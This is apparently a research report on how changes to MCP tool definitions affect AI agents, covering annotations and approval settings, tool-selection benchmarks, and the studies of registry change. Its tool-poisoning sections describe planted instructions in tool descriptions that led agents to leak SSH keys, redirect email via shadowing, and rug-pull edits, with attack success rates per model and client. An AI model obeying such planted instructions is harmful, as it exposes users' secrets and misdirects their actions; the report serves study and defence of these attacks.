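Chattopadhyay and colleagues found almost no harm from renaming and reordering parameters. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, handled 76.7% of 300 tasks correctly before the change and 76.0% after it, a difference of about two tasks. This is compatible with the earlier result, because each of these tasks came with only one tool, so a renamed tool couldn't lose calls to another. The same rename may be harmless for an agent with one email tool but determine which tool gets called when an agent has two.

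Rewriting a parameter's explanation can change the agent's plan even if the agent chooses the same tool. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel list. The ticket tool accepted either a place name or a station code, and the agent originally searched by city and earned a perfect score. The edited explanation added a true and seemingly helpful note that the agent could get station codes from another tool. The agent then looked up the codes, searched for trains between just one station in each city, and scored 5 out of 10. This is only one case, and the edit also added price filters, but it shows why a reviewer can't treat a parameter's explanation as mere documentation.

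Whether a client can catch such failures may depend on the model. In two sets of tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B failed 67 tasks that it had got right before the changes. Of those failures, 65 involved an invalid or incomplete call, which software can detect by checking the call against the schema. For the stronger models in *MCPEvol-Bench*, invalid calls didn't increase significantly, but planning and reasoning errors each rose by about a third. A schema check would miss the failure in the train search, because every call in it was valid.

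### One label on an unchanged tool

Annotations can change what happens after the model decides to call a tool. According to Anthropic's checklist for connector developers, a tool labeled read-only can run in Claude without confirmation for each call, while a tool labeled destructive always triggers a prompt to the user.

Suppose a calendar tool called `delete_events` has the destructive label, and a user asks Claude to clear Friday afternoon. Claude calls the tool, the app asks for confirmation, and the user sees a dentist appointment on the list and declines. If the developer then copies the search tool's annotations by mistake, `delete_events` gets the read-only label. Its name, description, schema and code haven't changed, so Claude will probably make the same call. But the app can now run it without confirmation, and the user may not notice that the dentist appointment was included until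 after it is deleted.

The opposite mistake, labeling the search tool as destructive, is safer but annoying. The user would have to approve every search, and after approving dozens of harmless ones, may stop reading the approval prompts.

A wrong label could also let a tool get around a stricter setting. In *Claude*, a short guide for users, Hartherz says that Claude's settings usually group a connector's tools into read-only tools and write or delete tools, and recommends blocking the second group to get read-only access. If Claude sorts the tools by their labels, a deletion tool mislabeled as read-only would be in the group that the user didn't block. These consequences follow from how the products work, but this report has no measurements of how often wrong labels cause harm in practice. The protocol's rule that clients shouldn't trust annotations from untrusted servers helps only if the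 client has another way to decide when to ask for approval.

The label applies to a whole tool, so it can be accurate only if everything the tool does is equally safe. This is why Anthropic's directory requires separate tools for read and write operations. The checklist gives the example of a catch-all `api_request` tool with a `method` parameter, where GET fetches data and DELETE removes it. Such a tool could delete data without a prompt if it were labeled read-only, while the user would see a prompt for every lookup if it were labeled destructive. Anthropic rejects the tool even if its description explains which methods are safe, because the description guides the model but doesn't give the client a separate label for each method. Anthropic also recommends splitting write operations into separate tools for creating, updating and deleting.

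Separate tools also make a reviewer more likely to notice when an agent gains a new permission. If a catch-all tool allowed only GET and had a read-only label, a developer could add DELETE to its allowed values and leave the label alone. The edit would look like a small schema change, but it would let an existing tool delete data without confirmation. With separate tools, the developer would have to add a new tool with its own name and label.

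### When ChatGPT has to ask

ChatGPT lets people choose how often connected apps must ask for permission. OpenAI introduced these controls in June 2026, according to its *Plugin UI changelog*. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the current options, shown below.

| Setting | When the app reads information | When the app makes a change |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks | ChatGPT asks |
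| Allow read actions | No prompt | ChatGPT asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | No prompt if the risk is low | No prompt if the risk is low; otherwise ChatGPT may ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | No prompt | No prompt for supported actions |

ChatGPT's standard settings for a whole account or workspace don't include "Allow all actions", though it may be available for a single app or connected account. An action may count as riskier if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase. How ChatGPT handles an action also depends on the app's capabilities, the permissions the user has granted and the workspace's policies, so changing one annotation may not have the direct effect it can have in Claude. OpenAI doesn't explain in this guidance how much annotations affect the outcome.

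Workspace administrators can also control whether an action is available at all. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that they can turn an app's read and write actions on or off individually, where the app supports this. If an administrator leaves searching on and turns deleting off, a user can't restore deletion by choosing a more permissive prompt setting. The connected service also applies its own permissions, so a user can't perform an action that is turned on in ChatGPT if their account lacks the right to do so.

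Administrators must also decide what happens when an app gains new actions. They can enable all of them, enable only read actions, or disable them all until someone reviews them. The choice applies only to actions added later. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* announced an update that added actions to four existing apps, including write actions where supported. If a workspace automatically enables every new action, such an update can let an app that could only look things up start editing files. Enabling only new read actions prevents this, provided that the app's actions are correctly classified as read or write.

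These settings cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Workspace Agents, which people build for particular jobs, have separate controls that the builder sets, so an administrator who tightens the prompt setting for conversations still has to check each agent.

### How a new tool affects the old ones

Enabling an action can also change what the model attempts, because it gives the model another tool to choose from. The effect depends mostly on whether the new tool resembles an existing one. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) measured how often a model picked the right tool as the researchers added more tools.

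| Tools available | Correct choice, unrelated tools added | Correct choice, similar tools added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 69.75% |

Adding four unrelated tools made almost no difference, but adding one similar tool lowered the score by 16.5 points. The arguments also got worse when similar tools were present, even when the model chose the right tool. So a new email tool could affect both how often the agent uses the old one and how well it fills in the recipient and subject.

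Other experiments also found that adding a tool can lower performance. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, adding one tool with an overlapping description lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 0.7 points for changing the schema and 1.3 for adding outdated examples or marketing language to the description. *MCPEvol-Bench* reports that adding a tool lowered scores by an estimated 0.96 points out of 10, the largest drop it reports for any kind of edit. The researchers designed this edit to leave the existing tools unchanged, so a reviewer who checked only the old definitions for changes would have missed it.

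Models are especially likely to call a new tool when it is described as more powerful. Anand and Chattaraj included look-alike tools with inflated descriptions, and the six commercial models called one in an average of 21.6% of the tasks where it was present. For instance, GPT-4.1 used a "research-grade" converter to turn 5 miles into kilometers when an ordinary one was available. This fits Wang's finding that models call a tool more often when its description includes praise, and here the effect appeared in larger models too.

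Models differed widely in how often they called the look-alikes. Across all six kinds that Anand and Chattaraj tried, an average of 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls per task went to a look-alike, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1 and 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. With look-alikes present, GPT-5.2 completed 11 percentage points fewer tasks, while Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant loss. When every task came with all six kinds, GPT-5.2 called look-alikes less often than when it had only some of them, but the two small models completed far fewer tasks.

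The effect of the number of tools is harder to isolate. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models found the right tool about 10 percentage points less often with 100 tools than with 10. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell from 98.4% to about 88%. These are older models, and a list of 100 tools is also more likely to contain similar ones. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), accuracy fell as the number of tools grew, but the tasks with more tools were also harder, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the number of tools.

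Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, offer a mathematical argument for showing the model fewer tools. They compare how often a filter includes at least one useful tool with how often a random selection of the same size would, and express the advantage as

log₂(filter's success rate ÷ random success rate).

Suppose an agent has 58 tools, four of which are useful for the task. A random selection of five includes a useful tool about 31% of the time, so a filter that always includes one does about 3.2 times better than chance, an advantage of 1.7 bits. If 20 tools are selected, the advantage falls to 0.28 bits, and if all 58 are selected, it is zero because every useful tool is included. The calculation is correct, but it shows only that presenting every tool does no filtering, which is true by definition. It doesn't establish that a model reading all 58 definitions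 will choose badly.

When an application searches a large tool library and loads only the best matches, near-duplicates can push the right tool out of the results. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) describes this in scientific problem-solving, where expanding a library from 100 to 500 tools sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding a tool can therefore prevent an existing tool's definition from reaching the model.

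Removing tools or parameters seems to do less harm than adding them. Liu and colleagues estimate that removing a tool lowered scores by 0.13 points and removing parameters raised them by 0.08, and both effects are small enough to be noise. But when they removed a tool, they also moved its essential functions into another one, so their estimate doesn't show what happens when a developer deletes the only tool that can do something the user needs.

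## What happens when someone plants instructions in a definition?

An agent may follow the planted instructions even if it never calls the tool they belong to. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In the broadest test so far, run in July 2026 on 18 models, the share of runs in which the agent followed the planted instructions ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The frameworks that connected those models to their tools had no defense designed to stop such attacks.

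### How the attack works

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the agent-security company Invariant Labs published on April 1, 2025. It refers to planted text that the model can see but the user can't. The attack is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that a model reads while working for someone else. Most indirect injections are in a web page, an email or a tool's result, so the agent encounters them only if it opens the page or email or calls the tool. A poisoned definition reaches the model as soon as the client passes on the server's list of tools, before the agent has done anything. The planted text is usually in the tool's description, but it can also be in a parameter's explanation or an annotation.

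Invariant Labs first demonstrated the attack on Cursor, using a tool that appeared to add two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read private files and send their contents along with the numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent sent the tool's server an SSH key, which is used to log in to other computers, and a configuration file of a kind that often contains passwords for other services. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the user approved it because the dialog hid the full input and showed a simplified summary that looked like addition.

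The attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The client puts the definitions from all connected servers into the same context, so text from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. Its second demonstration connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send emails and a hostile one that offered only the fake addition tool. The fake tool's definition contained a false rule about sending email, and the agent then sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The call went to the trusted tool, and the only sign of the attack was the address in the call's arguments.

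Limiting the hostile server's own permissions would not have prevented this. That server had no access to email and didn't need any, because the user had already given the agent access through the trusted server.

### MCPTox

Those demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on one client, but not how often it would succeed. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) published the first large benchmark, *MCPTox*, that August. They used 45 real MCP servers, with 353 tools in total, and left the servers unchanged. For each test, they added an invented tool with a poisoned definition to a server's genuine tools, as if the user had also connected a hostile server.

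GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 helped write the user requests and the poisoned definitions, working from a few examples. The researchers then checked each case by hand to make sure that the server's genuine tools could carry out the harmful action. This produced 1,348 cases of three types:

- The user asks for something the poisoned tool claims to do, and the planted text redirects the agent to a genuine tool for a harmful purpose.
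- The poisoned tool poses as a background process, and its text takes effect when the user asks for something related.
- The agent calls the tool the user wanted, but the planted text changes an argument, such as the recipient of a message.

An attack counted as successful only if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action. The average success rate was 36.5% across 20 set-ups. These covered 16 models, four of which were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The lowest rate was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14B without reasoning, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed an argument in a tool call succeeded most often, at 46.7% on average. The researchers suggest that these are harder for a model to notice because the user asked for the call itself.

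Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model carried on with the user's request. In 18.9% of the failures, however, the model tried to call the poisoned tool. The benchmark counts these as failures because the attack was supposed to keep that tool hidden, but the planted text had still influenced the model.

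Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is strongest for reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised the rate for Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%, and for the other three sizes of Qwen3 by 22 to 35 points. The evidence on size is weaker because, with reasoning on, Qwen3-14B had a lower rate than Qwen3-8B, and the largest model had a lower rate than Qwen3-32B.

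The models in this benchmark are now old, but one of its side experiments still helps interpret newer results. The experiment took planted instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark that puts them in tool results, and moved them into tool definitions. Qwen3-8B followed them 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it. This is probably because a tool's result is the newest text in the model's context, while a definition is one of many that have been there from the start. The instructions were also bare commands unrelated to the user's task. The experiment covered only one small model, but the gap between the two placements suggests that a model's resistance to injections in tool results may be a poor predictor of its resistance to poisoned definitions.

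MCPTox recorded the calls that models wrote and did not check whether those calls caused any harm.

### Twelve frameworks and 18 models

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, went further by executing the calls. They asked whether a framework, the library of code that a developer uses to connect a model to its tools, offers any protection. They tested 11 frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI, plus OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. Combining these 12 set-ups with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios gave 9,720 planned runs.

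In each run, the agent connected to two servers. The legitimate one had five tools for handling files and making web requests, and the hostile one supplied the poisoned material. The agent could read a folder containing a made-up secret. The user made an ordinary request. In most cases, the attack counted as successful if the agent made a call containing the attacker's address or the secret, if it read a planted file, or if the attacker's web server received a request.

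Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict (22.9%). This figure includes scenarios that planted instructions in tool results or other channels. In the 26 scenarios that planted them in the description, the rate was 27.2%. In one scenario that planted text in the annotations, the attack succeeded in 24.3% of runs, so a field meant mainly for the client can also influence the model.

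The secret demonstrably reached the attacker's web server in 255 runs, about 2.8% of those with a verdict. In another 487, the server received a request without the secret. The test design kept many other attacks from reaching that server. In 1,067 runs, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the hostile server's own tools, which recorded the call without sending anything on. A real hostile server would have received whatever the call contained, so 2.8% probably understates how much data such attacks could obtain. The 22.9% figure, however, includes many runs in which no secret left the machine.

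### What the frameworks changed

The study gives no comparable success rate for agents with a defense turned on. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code and found that every framework passed descriptions to the model without checking them for hostile content. Attack success rates were between 23.4% and 26.1% in nine of the 12 set-ups. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to any deliberate defense.

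Pydantic AI had a lower attack success rate, 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the hostile server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so these attacks failed before anything reached the model. Without those runs, Pydantic AI's rate would be 25%, about the same as the others'. The check is still useful because it stops a hostile tool from impersonating one the agent already has.

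AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, and no data reached the attacker's web server in any of its runs. The models still wrote the malicious calls, but AG2 rarely completed them because of how it executes tools. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice, since the calls could succeed if they were run differently. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code. The researchers suspect that safety training based on ordinary tool definitions carries over poorly to that format.

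The nine set-ups had similar averages, but individual models varied more between them. The median gap between a model's lowest and highest rates was 10.2 points, and the gap for Llama 4 Maverick was 36.5 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's average will hold in their framework.

### Which models resisted

The differences between models were much larger.

| Model | Attack success rate |
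|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

These results don't show that more capable models are generally more vulnerable. Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did about twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 runs, citing the poisoned description, whereas every model in MCPTox refused less than 3% of the time. So a model can learn to use tool descriptions without obeying every instruction in them.

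Shaikh and Montaruli think safety training is the most likely reason for the differences, but they did not test this. They based their scenarios on published attacks, and some models' training data may have included similar ones. A model that does well on these scenarios could therefore do worse on new attacks.

In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. A monitoring system that looked only for such warnings in the model's output might count these runs as successful defenses.

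The low rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 need more caution. Each model had the same rate in all nine of the similar set-ups, which might mean that it seldom called tools in them. The researchers did not measure how often the models completed the tasks without an attack, so a model that was bad at using tools could look safe.

### Seven clients

Most people use agents through ready-made clients, which add their own instructions, file permissions and approval dialogs. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these clients in November 2025. They connected each client to a hostile server and tried four attacks. In the results below, "partial" means that the attack worked to some extent or came with a warning or other limit.

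| Client | Reading private files | Logging the user's activity | Creating a misleading link | Running a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
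| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

Most of the protection came from the models. Five of the seven clients passed descriptions on without checking them, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, checked them only partly. The file-reading attack failed in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to carry it out. The paper also credits Cline with detecting suspicious patterns, but the warning it quotes is in the first person and reads like the model's reply. If the model wrote it, a user who switched Cline to a different model could lose that protection.

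Some attacks failed because of the tool's interface rather than because anything detected them. The researchers found that Gemini CLI and Claude Code, which run in a text terminal, could not create a link that hid its destination. Continue did create the misleading link, but users could see the real address by hovering over it.

The clients also differed in what they showed the user. Cline and Claude Code displayed tool descriptions on their configuration pages, so a careful user could read the planted text during set-up. Once the agent was working, Claude Desktop's approval dialog included all the arguments of a call, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long ones. Cursor hid the arguments behind a simplified display, much as it had in Invariant Labs' demonstration seven months earlier.

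Huang and colleagues argue that the client matters more than the model, which seems to contradict the framework study. Their experiment can't establish that claim, because the clients did not all run the same model. Cursor used its default mix of models, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. Cursor's poor results could be due to its model, its broad access to files or its lack of checks.

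The clients that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 provide better evidence. Claude Desktop and Continue blocked the file-reading attack, while Claude Code blocked it only partly, so the client can make a difference even when the model is the same. This is compatible with the framework study, where every model received the same instructions and tools and the frameworks had less room to differ.

The paper reports success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor, but each rate is based on only four attacks. Claude Desktop's 0% does not count its one partial result, in which the logging tool did not start by itself but could run if the user asked for it. The script test is also hard to interpret, because Cursor and Cline ran the script after an explicit instruction, apparently from the user. The results are a year old and these products change often, so the table is a poor guide to which client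 is safest today.

### What developers report about newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic both report progress against prompt injection in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect injection attacks the model resisted in internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The card also says that the security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 such attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. That chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

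The same model can therefore have a failure rate of 0.21% or 8.5%, depending on the test. Part of the gap comes from counting repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0021)¹⁵ ≈ 3.1%.

The rest presumably comes from differences between the two sets of attacks. Repetition matters for tool poisoning as well, because the definition is in the model's context for every task until someone removes it. An agent that ignores the planted text on one task may follow it on a later one, when the user's request fits the text better.

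Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, calls the model its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injections. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Anthropic's tests include this fallback, so the result describes the product more than the model alone.

Neither company gives a separate figure for poisoned tool definitions. Anthropic describes an injection as an instruction hidden in content that the agent processes during a task, such as an email in the user's inbox. OpenAI refers to malicious instructions in third-party content. A poisoned definition arguably fits both descriptions, and training against one kind of injection may well help with the other. But injections transferred poorly from tool results to definitions in MCPTox, so the companies' figures are only indirect evidence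 about tool poisoning.

### Why the rates can't be compared

The drop from 36.5% in 2025 to 22.9% in 2026 is weak evidence that tool poisoning has become less effective. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 70.9% in MCPTox but 3.6% in the framework study. The exact versions may have differed, but a gap this large probably has more to do with the tests than with the model.

The studies counted success differently. MCPTox counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool for the harmful action, and it counted a call to the hostile tool as a failure. In the framework study, a call to a hostile tool could count as a success if it contained the attacker's address. MCPTox looked at the calls a model wrote, while the framework study counted only calls that the agent actually sent. Huang and colleagues judged each attack from the client's behavior. Gray Swan's figure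 covers up to 15 attempts.

The attackers also had different goals. Many MCPTox cases only changed an argument in a call that the user wanted, such as an email's recipient. The framework study focused on the theft of a secret, which usually required actions unrelated to the user's request. A model might be good at noticing only one of these kinds of attack.

An overall average also depends on which models the researchers include. Five of the 18 models in the framework study were Anthropic's, and without them the average rises from 22.9% to 29.4%. None of these averages estimates how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the models, tools and attacks and gave every agent planted instructions.

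Comparisons within a study are more reliable, since the models face the same attacks under the same rules. Shaikh and Montaruli ran all their tests twice, and 93.5% of the individual verdicts were the same both times. Their table could help a company choose between two models, but the company would still need to test the model with its own client and tools.

### Does the user have to connect a hostile server first?

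Software makers often reply that an attacker can poison a definition only if the user has already connected a server the attacker controls. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organizations, and all four rejected them. Microsoft replied that an attacker targeting its AutoGen framework "must already control the MCP server", and that AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. The company behind Haystack, deepset, expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other outside service, though it agreed to clarify the implications in its documentation.

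This reply is fairly convincing for a server that runs on the user's own computer. Such a server often has the same access to files as the user, so a hostile one could steal them without influencing a model.

That argument is less convincing for a remote server, which normally sees only what the client sends it. A poisoned definition can give that server's operator indirect access to the user's files and other services. Someone who connects a stranger's weather server may accept the risk of a bad forecast, but probably doesn't realize the server could affect where the agent sends email.

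Even careful vetting covers only the definitions that the server offers at the time. The server can change a definition after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. Suppose a user checks a calendar server, finds nothing wrong and connects it. A year later, the developer sells the server or an intruder takes over the developer's account, and the new owner or intruder adds hostile instructions to a tool's description.

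MCP doesn't require users to approve a tool again when its definition changes, so they may get no second chance to check it. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks compared new descriptions with earlier ones. The frameworks requested the tool list at most once per session, so a hostile edit would usually reach the model at the start of the next session. If the new text only changed how the agent used other tools, the edited tool might never appear in the user's record of the agent's work.

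These studies don't report a separate success rate for rug pulls. The model probably responds as it would to a definition that was malicious from the start, because a new session gives it only the current definition, usually with no sign that the text has changed. A rug pull helps the attacker because a person may have approved the harmless version and stopped looking.

The maintainers of MCP's software kit rejected a report about rug pulls, arguing that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right that a hostile server can't be trusted to announce its own changes, which is one reason Invariant Labs recommends that clients pin approved definitions. But reviewing calls helps only if the reviewer can see what is in them. In the email demonstration, the user had asked for the message and the agent used the right tool, so the reviewer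 would have had to notice the wrong address.

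## How often do definitions change, and has poisoning been found in use?

Tool definitions change often in the few collections of servers where researchers have compared old and new versions. Nobody has a comparable record for the official MCP registry, which stores a short listing for each server but not its tool definitions. Searches of public servers have found almost no poisoned descriptions apart from demonstrations. In August 2026, a security company found a real campaign that used changing definitions to target passwords and keys, but the company reported no victims.

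### Changes in the official registry

A registry listing contains the server's name, a description of at most 100 characters, and usually a package to download or the address of a remote server. It doesn't include the names, descriptions or schemas of the server's tools. Researchers can follow listings over time by saving public data, as the two largest studies of change in MCP did.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions, the oldest from September 2025. Only 8,900 servers had more than one version. For those, the paper compared each version's description, packages and remote addresses with the previous version's.

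Just over half of the 8,900 servers (51.1%) had changed at least one of these. Kraishan counts 40.6% as having made a silent change, in which the listing keeps the same identifiers but its meaning or destination changes. Any rewording of the description counts as a silent change, and 36.4% of the servers had reworded theirs, so the total may include edits that only corrected a typo.

A more worrying silent change is a move to a different host, which could mean that an attacker has taken over the server. The remote addresses of 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host while their names in the registry stayed the same. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, such as a switch to a new hosting company, but the registry's data doesn't show which ones were.

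Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, probably because many developers publish a listing, notice a mistake and correct it. A listing that a user reviewed on its first day could therefore have changed later that day.

### How quickly a check goes out of date

Kraishan's percentages cover however long each server had been listed, so a reviewer can't use them to decide how soon to look again. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked changes to listings over a fixed period, using 120 copies of the registry saved between April 30 and July 28, 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 over those 88.6 days. For every copy, Bharti computed one fingerprint of each server's whole listing and another of its description, then looked for fingerprints that changed.

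Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers had changed something in their listing and 3.3% had changed the description. The share that changed anything was 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3% in three non-overlapping 30-day periods, so it is fairly stable. After 89 days the shares were 19.1% and 6.9%, but these are based on the registry in early May, when it was much smaller.

It is easy to get a far higher number from the same data. On a typical day, 1.465% of listings changed. Compounding that rate over 30 days gives

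1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%,

which is three times what Bharti measured. The formula assumes that a server that changed yesterday is no more likely than any other to change today. In fact, some servers change again and again. Suppose a registry has 1,000 servers and 15 of them change each day. The formula predicts that about 36% will have changed after 30 days, but if the same 15 servers change every day, the true share is 1.5%.

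The real registry is between those extremes. Among the 18,748 servers that Bharti observed at least ten times, three quarters never changed, and the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of the changes.

Anyone who screens the registry for suspicious descriptions and rechecks only the 5% of servers that have changed most would miss most of the servers that change later. Bharti ranked servers by their changes in the first 44 or 60 days and checked which ones changed afterward. The top 5% included 26% to 29% of the ranked servers that later changed anything in their listing. When Bharti repeated the test for descriptions alone, the top 5% included only about a fifth of the ranked servers that later changed their description.

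Servers that rewrote their description in the first half of the period were about five times as likely as others to rewrite it in the second half. But after 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had ever changed their description, so a reviewer who rechecked 5% of the registry, starting with those servers, would have covered nearly all of them. The order for checking the remaining servers would be arbitrary.

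New servers make the problem worse. About half of the servers that changed in the later period had joined the registry after Bharti ranked it, so no ranking made at that time could have included them. When those servers are counted too, the top 5% covered only 9% to 12% of the servers that changed their descriptions. New servers also change more often. In one group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, description changes fell from 3.6 per 1,000 servers a day in the first week to 0.7 in the last.

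Bharti recommends rechecking each description as soon as its fingerprint changes, with a regular sweep of the whole registry as a backup. About 39 descriptions change each day, so rechecking them takes little work, but it requires an up-to-date copy of the registry. By July 28, 747 of the 18,543 verdicts from Bharti's own scanner (4%) applied to text that the registry no longer published. About half of those were already out of date when the scanner produced them, because it was reading an old copy.

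### Why the two studies differ

A reader could easily take 51% and 12% for rival estimates of the same thing, but the studies counted different servers over different periods.

| | Kraishan | Bharti |
|---|---|---|
| Servers counted | 8,900 with more than one version | All servers listed at the start of a 30-day period |
| Time covered | Up to 11 months | 30 days |
| What counts as a change | New description, packages or remote details | A change to any field in the listing |
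| Changed at all | 51.1% | 11.9% |
| Changed the description | 36.4% | 3.3% |

The share of servers that changed depends heavily on which servers are counted. Kraishan left out 12,743 servers with a single version because there was nothing to compare. If those count as unchanged, the share falls from 51% to 21% of the registry. In Bharti's data, 24.8% of servers changed at least once over the full 88.6 days. The 21% and 24.8% figures are close partly by luck, since Bharti covered a shorter period but counted more kinds of change, presumably including a new version number.

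The gap for descriptions shrinks in the same way. Kraishan's count comes to 15% of all servers over up to 11 months, compared with Bharti's 6.9% over 89 days. The longer period could account for much of the remaining difference. Bharti's 12% is the better guide to how likely a listing is to change in the next month.

Neither study measured how often the text that reaches the model changes. Both tracked a short description of the whole server, but the model reads the descriptions and schemas of the individual tools. A developer can rewrite every tool description without changing the server description, or publish a new version that leaves every tool unchanged. Kraishan and Bharti both acknowledge this limitation. It is the biggest gap in the public evidence on this subject, and a larger study of the same listings would not fill it.

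In Bharti's data, 861 servers stated their tool counts in their blurbs, which gives some indirect evidence of how the tools themselves changed. These counts changed 265 times, and 248 of the changes were increases, for a net gain of 2,435 tools. Nobody checked the counts against the real tool lists. But if they are roughly right, agents are gaining many new tools through updates, and a new tool can draw calls away from existing ones.

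### Studies of the definitions themselves

To recover an old definition, a researcher usually has to install an old release of the server, start it and request its tool list. In *SchemaCaps* (2026), Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee did this for 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They compared successive releases of each package, which gave 565 pairs. If an update edited three tools, they counted three changes.

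These pairs contained 2,004 changes to existing tools and 907 new tools. In 807 (40%) of the changes to existing tools, only the description or title was different. Someone who compared only the schemas would have missed these edits, including rewritten descriptions that could change which tool a model picks.

The overall average was about 3.5 changed tools per pair, but the rate differed greatly between two groups of servers. MCP's official reference servers had 109 changes in 337 pairs, or about one for every three updates. Popular servers from other developers had 1,895 changes in 228 pairs, or more than eight per update. A single decision can produce dozens of changes. For example, the developers of a mobile-automation server added the same two arguments to 37 tools.

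Some updates gave the agent more power without breaking anything. In at least 76 cases, by the researchers' hand-checked count, the developer added or widened an argument that determines what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. For example, an update to Desktop Commander's tool for running commands let the model also choose which command interpreter would run them. Every old call still worked, so a developer who tested only for compatibility would have had no reason to hold back the update, but a user who had approved the earlier tool might have objected.

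Before making the artificial edits for their benchmark, Liu and colleagues collected a larger set of real release histories, covering 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools a server started with and removed another 22.1%. The most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and added tools.

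This is the broadest evidence that definitions change and that developers often edit the descriptions. It doesn't give a rate of change, because it compares each server's first version with its latest, and some packages had much longer histories than others. So the 54.6% of tools changed or removed can't be compared with Bharti's 11.9% of listings changed in a month.

Both samples also probably underrepresent abandoned servers, whose definitions presumably change less. Ameur and colleagues chose official servers and the most downloaded ones, and Liu and colleagues could use only 515 of the 1,461 packages they downloaded because the rest wouldn't run.

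For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) picked 400 npm servers at random from the official registry and tried once to start each of them, without repairing any or supplying credentials. Only 195 started and returned a tool list, for a total of 2,766 tools. Of the rest, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable.

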